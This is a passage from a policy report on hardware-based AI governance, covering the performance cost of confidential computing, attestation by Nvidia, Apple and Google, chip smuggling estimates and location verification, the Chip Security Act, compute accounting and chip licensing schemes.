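Model size explains little of this variation. With protection on, a B300 multiplies matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The losses come from communication. On a B200, protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the CPU sends to the GPU. The serving program vLLM sends about 185 instructions for every step in which it adds one token to each answer, so protection should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. When Asad and Grunseid tested this on a model with nine billion weights, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, almost exactly the predicted difference. Bundling the instructions removes most of the delay.

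The 34 to 39 per cent loss has another cause. Serving software normally starts the GPU on the next step before the previous step's tokens have reached the CPU. With protection on, that transfer holds up the program, so the GPU sits idle. A patch that moves the waiting to a separate worker nearly eliminates the loss. On the B300, turning off one scheduling option had a similar effect. In a separate test of the 27-billion-weight model, turning it off cut the loss from 21 to 9 per cent.

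With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows the work, and software can reduce this slowdown but not remove it. It is the main slowdown in training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly. It also explains why MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14 per cent of its performance when its answers were only 256 tokens long. Reading the question needs a lot of communication between GPUs, and it makes up more of the total work when the answer is short.

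Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "near-native performance" and no code changes. The measurements support each promise separately, but customers may not get both at once. The model with eight billion weights ran without code changes but lost more than a third of its speed.

Asad and Grunseid also report that protection doesn't raise energy use. That holds for their tuned set-ups, but their figures for the unpatched one show an increase. At the heaviest load, the GPU's power fell from 687 to 543 watts and its output from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so each token took about 29 per cent more energy.

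Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have a reason to prefer small losses. This makes the large losses they report more believable. The small ones need more caution, especially on the B300, where most figures come from a single run and a 1.1 per cent difference could be chance.

Studies of the H100 are now mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises two of them. One found that transfers between CPU and GPU were an important source of delay, and the other found that swapping models took longer with protection on. The slowdown has the same cause on newer chips, but the relative loss can be larger because the GPU has become faster and the protected connection hasn't. Yin and Wang ran the same set-up on two Blackwell chips and lost about 10 per cent on the slower RTX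 Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the B300.

### What the vendors offer

| Vendor | Where it protects data | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | On its GPUs since the H100 generation, together with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU | The model's owner, using Nvidia's reference values for the GPU |
| AMD | In virtual machines on its server CPUs (SEV-SNP) | Whoever deploys the system |
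| Intel | In virtual machines on its server CPUs (TDX) | The customer, or Intel's own checking service |
| Apple (Private Cloud Compute) | On Apple's own servers, and since June 2026 also on Google's | The user's Apple device |
| Google (Private AI Compute) | On its TPUs and on AMD CPUs | Mostly Google's internal systems |

AMD and Intel supply the CPUs for systems in which another company's chip runs the model. For example, Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with two AMD CPUs and eight Nvidia GPUs. Intel also sells a service that checks both the CPU and the GPU. The service verifies the CPU's report itself but forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, and Intel warns that customers get no result if Nvidia's service is down.

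Apple and Google use attestation to protect personal data that people send from their phones. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud, with Nvidia GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* sets out unusually strict conditions. Apple devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all the programs for outside researchers to inspect. Parts that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, to make it harder to slip in a tampered one. Google's part includes open-source software for the host computers, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple planned to phase in the protections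 over the summer.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened" TPU system on which administrators can't open a command line, surrounded by CPUs that run AMD's confidential virtual machines. Google's servers check one another against internal reference values. Google releases a secret key only to servers that pass, and a user's phone accepts a server that can use that key. Google publishes hashes of the programs and has said it will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

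In its document, Google promises that a user's data is available to no one else, "including Google". Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, support a narrower claim. They work for NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system. They concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee, and that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google designs the chips, writes the software and runs the system that determines which servers are genuine. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review, which did not cover the AMD-based part of the platform.

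### Protecting weights, users and audits

Nvidia calls theft by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for companies that supply models. The main safety concern is what a thief could do with the weights, such as retraining the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In the running example, attestation keeps the weights from the operator's administrators and from hackers who control the operator's system software. It protects less against attacks on the developer. Someone who steals the decryption key doesn't need to break into the GPU, and a flaw in the developer's virtual machine could leak the weights from inside. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* therefore requires every component that handles readable weights or user data to be inside the attested area.

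The same protection can hide users' data from the operator. In the setup Google Cloud describes, an app checks the server's attestation and encrypts each question so that only that server can read it. A hospital could then use a rented model without showing patient records to the cloud company. But hiding the data also makes misuse harder to notice. In Nvidia's design for running a developer's model in a customer's data centre, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, so it can't spot a customer who is planning a cyberattack. One remedy is to run the checks inside the protected area, as Google's system does with a filter that examines each answer before it goes back to the phone.

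Attestation can also help an auditor check which model a company is serving. This takes an extra step in Nvidia's design, because the weights arrive as a separate encrypted file that the measurement of the virtual machine doesn't cover. The developer can build the expected hash of the weights into the virtual machine and have it reject weights that don't match. An auditor who tested the model in March can then request a new report from a server in June to check whether it is still using the same weights.

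An audit can protect both the developer's secrets and the auditor's. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that protected hardware could let auditors test a model without getting its weights. The auditor may also want to hide the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions in a "privacy-preserving environment".

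An auditor learns only about the servers it checks. A company could run the approved model on those servers and a different model on others. Apple's approach is stronger here because every user's device checks the server before sending it anything. Proposals to verify a chip's location or how much computing it has done could build on the same signed reports, but they need additional evidence.

### What a matching hash leaves open

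Attestation can't show whether a model is safe. If a developer trains a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, its hash will match the reference value, because the developer calculated the reference value from that model. The hash also doesn't show how similar two models are. Changing one weight slightly produces a completely new hash, and so does removing all the model's refusals. The auditor still has to test the model's behaviour, and attestation only helps to establish that the results apply to the model in use.

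A valid report also doesn't mean that the chip calculates correctly. The faulty GPUs in the previous section could load approved software, sign a valid report and then return wrong numbers. A start-up measurement doesn't reveal a later break-in either. If an attacker exploits a bug in the serving program an hour after launch, the original measurement is still correct. The email accounts and payment systems that a deployer connects to an agent are usually outside the protected area too.

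Knowing which program a server is running helps a user little if they can't inspect that program. A hash identifies a program without showing what it does, so Apple's plan to publish its programs would let outsiders inspect more than Google's published hashes do.

### Whom must the user still trust?

The user has to trust the chip's vendor above all. A vendor that controls the root of trust could certify a fake chip or sign firmware that secretly copies data. Nvidia also publishes the reference values for its GPUs and runs a service that checks the reports, so a dishonest or hacked Nvidia could approve its own bad firmware. The security company CENSUS tested H100s with Intel CPUs and found that the attestation worked as expected, but that outsiders could not verify the firmware it depends on. Similarly, Gu and colleagues couldn't establish for certain which of two processors on the H100 produces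 the attestation report.

*Fully homomorphic encryption* offers an alternative in principle. It lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout, so the hardware's maker never sees it. Anderson and colleagues judge it many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, and conclude that for the foreseeable future users have to trust the maker of the chip that runs the model. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors reduces the danger from either one, but it doesn't help if the GPU, which has to read the data, contains a hidden way to send it out.

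Users must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine, since researchers have used such access to defeat some of these protections. Nvidia's threat model, which builds on those of Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, assumes that an attacker may control the host computer, tap the connection between CPU and GPU, or remove the GPU and put it back, according to Gu and colleagues. It excludes attacks such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. It also doesn't cover loss of service, since the operator can always switch the server off.

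*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that commercial hardware protections are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also list resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem. How much this matters depends on where the server is. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, all of which make it harder for an employee to take a GPU apart. Nvidia has proposed running developers' most advanced models in customers' own data centres, which would remove these safeguards because the customer who might want the weights would also own the building.

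## Can a vendor find out where its chips are?

A signed attestation report identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. An H100 produces the same report in Kuala Lumpur as in Shenzhen. Location matters to the US government because it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

Jensen Huang has changed his account of whether smugglers get around those restrictions. On a trip to Taiwan in May 2025, he said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes (Caro, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputes at length his claim that there was no evidence. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."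 He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The first statement was hard to defend even when he made it, because there was already evidence of smuggling, though not proof. In August 2024, *The New York Times* and *The Information* described large smuggling deals. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained Nvidia chips.

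### How many chips reach China?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

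Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted from lawful supply chains or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, which means four chips are smuggled for every one detected. It considers rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, so the ratio could be anywhere from ten to just over one. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

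The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, which is mildly reassuring, but the second method's main assumptions come from CNAS, so the two organisations' results don't independently confirm each other. The first method relies heavily on two disputed cases, which make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. One involves servers built by Supermicro, and the other involves chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

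Customs records are a more independent source. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A sixfold difference in this product is suspicious, though two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons. The chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure is the power of whole data centres, which is about twice the chips' own rating, it equals roughly a million H100s or 750,000 B200s.

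### What prosecutors allege

The largest US case concerns Supermicro servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold them to a company in Southeast Asia that lacked the capacity to use so many, and that brokers moved most of them to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically traces $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges against him.

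In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal exports. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). In a separate case, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

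Smugglers often use simple methods. CNAS describes shell companies and shipments relabelled as tea or toys. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

Some of these orders should have looked odd to anyone who asked where the machines would go. The buyer in the Supermicro case was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. But Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final buyer. To know where a chip is after two or three sales, Nvidia needs either honest reports from every company along the way or evidence from the chip.

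### How signal delay limits distance

*Delay-based location verification* relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. As in attestation, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number to sign. This computer, called a *landmark server*, is at a known location and times the reply.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so

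greatest possible distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 1,900 kilometres away.

The measurement gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, not its position. The chip may be closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip in the building next door to the server could also take 10 milliseconds to reply. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China, but it might still be in Kuala Lumpur. The measurement can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside.

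Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside every server's circle. A cheating owner can delay the replies but can't speed them up, and a delay makes the circles larger. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that cheating would therefore draw attention, since the possible area would grow until it included places where the chip isn't allowed.

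Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner with a microwave or satellite link could reply faster than fibre allows. A cautious verifier would use this higher speed, which raises the maximum distance in the example from 1,000 kilometres to 1,500 and still excludes Hainan. The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could install it on a cheap computer near the landmark server, and that computer would answer promptly while the GPU worked in China.

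Distance from the border also matters a great deal. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so to show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, a landmark server there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds, or 0.9 at the cautious speed. That limit includes the time the chip takes to sign. The verifier could subtract the shortest time that type of chip needs to sign, but only if it knows that time accurately.

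Transformer reports that the method has worked in a demonstration on H100s, with landmark servers on Google's ordinary cloud service. Among its supporters, the Center for AI Safety's campaign page *The Chip Security Act* gives its accuracy as about 50 miles (80 kilometres), while Dorsey writes of "country-level precision". An 80-kilometre limit allows 0.8 milliseconds for the whole round trip, so it would require a landmark server close to the data centre and very little delay along the route. Country-level precision is the safer expectation, and it is enough for chips in most of Malaysia.

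The equipment would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank cited by Transformer, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, and that rolling out the firmware might cost less than a million dollars. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the higher figure being about the price of four Blackwell racks.

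### Satellites, declarations and visits

| Method | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A greatest distance from a known server | The chip is offline, the reply is slow, or someone has stolen the key |
| Satellite positioning | A position to within metres | Weak signals indoors; false signals |
| Customer's own report | Where the customer says the chip is | The customer lies or doesn't know |
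| Site visit | Which machines are in a building that day | The owner moves machines before or after |

Transformer notes that satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. An aerial on the roof would pick up the signals, but it would make faking a location even easier, because it would give the aerial's position and not the chip's.

Site visits produce the most direct evidence, but Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows how hard it is to interpret. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked its sites in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang has said it "counted every one". Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre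 operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

If Nvidia's later count is right, Epoch AI's total of alleged diversions falls by up to two-fifths, but outsiders can't tell whether it is. Signed replies from the chips would have narrowed the dispute, since each reply identifies one chip and a landmark server can repeat the query every hour. They wouldn't have settled it completely, because a server in a warehouse is normally switched off and can't reply. Someone would still have to inspect servers in person, though perhaps far fewer.

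### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers who want to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could also indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

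A year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia presented the same product, Fleet Intelligence, as an anti-smuggling measure. It said customers could use it to "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for *neoclouds* outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, unlike general cloud operators such as Amazon. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

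The requirement matters because it covers companies like Megaspeed, but it doesn't cover a university, a trading company or a shell company that never claims to be a cloud operator. Nvidia's statement on the requirement gives no starting date and no penalty for customers who turn the software off.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. By the Voronoi count given earlier, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If all of them were B200s, that would be about 1.3 million chips, and the tool's coverage would equal about 8 per cent of that quarter's sales.

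The value of the location data also depends on where the software gets it. If the customer enters the data centre's address, Fleet Intelligence is a more convenient form of self-reporting. If the chip signs a timed reply to a landmark server, the location would be much harder for a dishonest customer to fake. Power and temperature readings are useful for running a data centre but are little help in working out which country it is in.

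### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress want to require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced a House version with Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply.

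The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga proposed adding the text to a larger bill. His proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country the Secretary names.

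Despite the bill's name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The text accepts any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or from another organisation the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- another method, or a combination, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

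The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A data centre in Norway might need only an annual statement, while one in Malaysia might have to respond to a landmark server. The Secretary could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Without this duty, there would be no consequences when a smuggled chip stops responding, as it is likely to do.

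The scheme doesn't apply to chips in the United States, and it can't be used to demand physical changes to hardware for location verification. The text also doesn't direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder the chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety describes this clause as an explicit ban on kill switches, but it means only that the law doesn't order them. A vendor could still choose to add one, and the government's other export powers would stay as they are.

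The bill is closer to becoming law than it has ever been. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related chip bills for the first time on 3 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill included it by 8 December, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Negotiators may have changed the details since June. If the bill passes this month with the one-year deadline intact, companies may not have to comply until December 2027.

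### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

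Foster is the only source for that conversation, and he is a sponsor of the bill. Still, it has become hard to call location verification infeasible now that Nvidia requires some customers to use a tool that does it. It is fairer to call the method untested, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner and a few H100s doesn't show how well it would work with millions of chips, unreliable networks and people trying to cheat it.

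In July 2025 the SIA and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before it passed any law. The Center for AI Safety replies that this is circular, because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. The June text partly meets the industry's request. It first orders an assessment of costs and methods, with a report to Congress within 210 days, and then requires verification only as far as that report recommends.

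The trade groups also pointed out that many data centres are *air-gapped* (not connected to outside networks), so their chips can't answer a landmark server. The bill allows audits and statements instead. This is sensible for a military laboratory, but it also gives a smuggler a reason to claim that a data centre is air-gapped. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say that they must be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can borrow machines for the day to replace missing ones.

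The objection with the most commercial backing is that customers abroad won't want American chips that report on them. They might turn to Huawei, and the US would lose both the sale and the ability to track anything. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia includes location checks in its wider argument against "backdoors". Supporters answer that the timed reply reveals nothing about the customer's data or models, and that the US could safely sell more chips to countries such as Malaysia if it could check that they stayed there. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to consider loosening export rules for chips with such mechanisms. It would also let the Secretary waive the requirements, under strict conditions, if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

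Neither side has much evidence about how customers would react. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds should provide some, since those customers will have to accept the software or buy elsewhere.

Supporters' assurances about privacy are weaker than their assurances about the technology. The Center for AI Safety says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. That may have been true of an earlier draft, but the register in the June text would give the government the location and user of every covered chip abroad.

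The trade groups' letter also warned that the measures might not achieve their stated goals. Location verification doesn't physically stop a chip from crossing a border, and a chip in China that stops reporting its location will keep working there. Its main use is to show which buyer's chips have disappeared, so that the vendor can refuse the next order and investigators know where to start. Investigators need the help because BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true, but only the vendor can issue the firmware and identify which chips should be reporting.

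Even perfect location data would miss Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which is a large part of the problem. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A chip in Malaysia training a model for a customer in Hangzhou would pass every location check, so controlling that use falls to the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access.

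## Could chips enforce limits on how they are used?

Limiting what a chip does, rather than where it is, requires a trustworthy record of its work or a way to stop it. Researchers have proposed chips that report how much computation they have done, stop without a valid licence, or work only in limited groups. The most ambitious proposal adds a second processor that checks compliance with whatever rules the parties agree on. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concluded that the ones an international treaty would need most are also the least developed.

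### Counting the operations in a training run

The law already treats training computation as a sign of risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

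A cluster of 10,000 chips can reach the EU threshold in a month. Suppose each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and runs at 40 per cent of it for 30 days (2.59 million seconds):

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

The peak rate doubles in eight-bit arithmetic, and the Act counts both kinds of operation equally, so the same cluster could pass the threshold in about 15 days.

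Regulators rely on the developer to tell them how many operations a training run used. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check this number. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud operator can partly check it from the bill. For example, a bill for 7.2 million chip-hours means the run used at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the total if every chip ran at its peak rate. The operator can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, but can't tell from the bill whether the run passed 10²⁵.

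Operators can also look at power use and network traffic to see whether a customer is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a training run among several operators. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, by dividing it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

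A count from the chips would avoid some of these problems. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, a meter on each chip records its activity, and the chip signs the reading with a secret key, as it does in attestation. Someone then has to add up the readings from thousands of chips without counting anything twice. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose signed "receipts" that travel with the data. When three chips produce an intermediate result, its receipt lists how many operations each contributed. The next chip adds its own work, and so on until the final weights. The last receipt can show that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact number.

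Receipts could also show that a developer has not trained a large model. The 10,000 chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month, so the developer would have to account for all that capacity, including idle time. This works only if the regulator knows about all the developer's chips, because an undeclared cluster would produce no receipts.

Some of the hardware needed to enforce limits exists. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari thinks a national regulator could use them if the country's cloud operators cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

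### What the count leaves out

The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier examples took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it falls below the EU threshold. It uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates, or 2 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Suppose its developer lets it make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, of 10,000 tokens each, and keeps the best. That takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many. The model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its training count hasn't changed.

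Counting operations at inference as well wouldn't help much. If 100 million people each asked the model for 1,000 tokens a day, the total would pass 10²⁵ operations in 500 days, even if they only wanted recipes. A criminal who used it to plan one cyberattack would add little to the total. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, also notes that attestation can't show whether a result was harmful.

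Hardware controls can supplement checks on individual requests, but they can't replace all of them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares Ansari's hardware mechanisms with 20 ways of governing models in use and finds a direct or near-direct counterpart for 12 of the 20. In one pair, a cloud operator can check identity for each account, and a model provider can check it for each request.

A developer can also stay below the threshold by building on an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. In *distillation*, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that may be nearly as capable. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. A count of training operations is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but a low count is poor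 evidence that a model is safe.

### Licences that run out

*Offline licensing* would let a regulator stop a chip without being able to contact it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that needs only new firmware:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator returns a small signed file that names the chip, gives the licence a number and allows a certain amount of work.
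2. The chip verifies the signature and checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The owner can carry the licence file in on a memory stick, so the scheme also works in data centres with no outside connection.

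Under a licence, a smuggled chip would stop working when its allowance ran out, whereas location verification would not affect the chip directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using licences worldwide as a "pause button", so that an international authority could halt large training runs by refusing to renew them.

Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's fuses, each of which can change only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each weekly licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Longer licences would use fewer bits, but the regulator would have to wait longer for a refusal to take effect. Owners might also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests asking for signed proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more.

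Companies already sell chips with restrictions of this kind. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain features of Intel processors. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, points out that Nvidia has limited how fast some of its gaming GPUs can mine cryptocurrency. But in March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. Petrie warns that a vendor's mistake could also undermine licensing. If the vendor signs one flawed version of the firmware, an owner who never installs the fix can keep exploiting the flaw.

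Firmware also offers little protection against someone who can take the chip apart. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary operation, such as routing data, and stops when its own licence runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

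Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once the designer adds protection against attacks that use voltage glitches or measurements of power consumption. Issuing the licences would also be a large job. In the main design, every block generates a random number and needs a licence that matches it. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences daily. The signing would be automatic, but a great many data centres couldn't work without the signing service.

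### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so limiting their connections could prevent large training runs without affecting smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two forms of this limit. In a *fixed set*, the vendor sells the chips in a group, or pod, with fast links inside and only a slow link to the outside. With an *adjustable cap*, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the others before exchanging data and connects to no more than a set number, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

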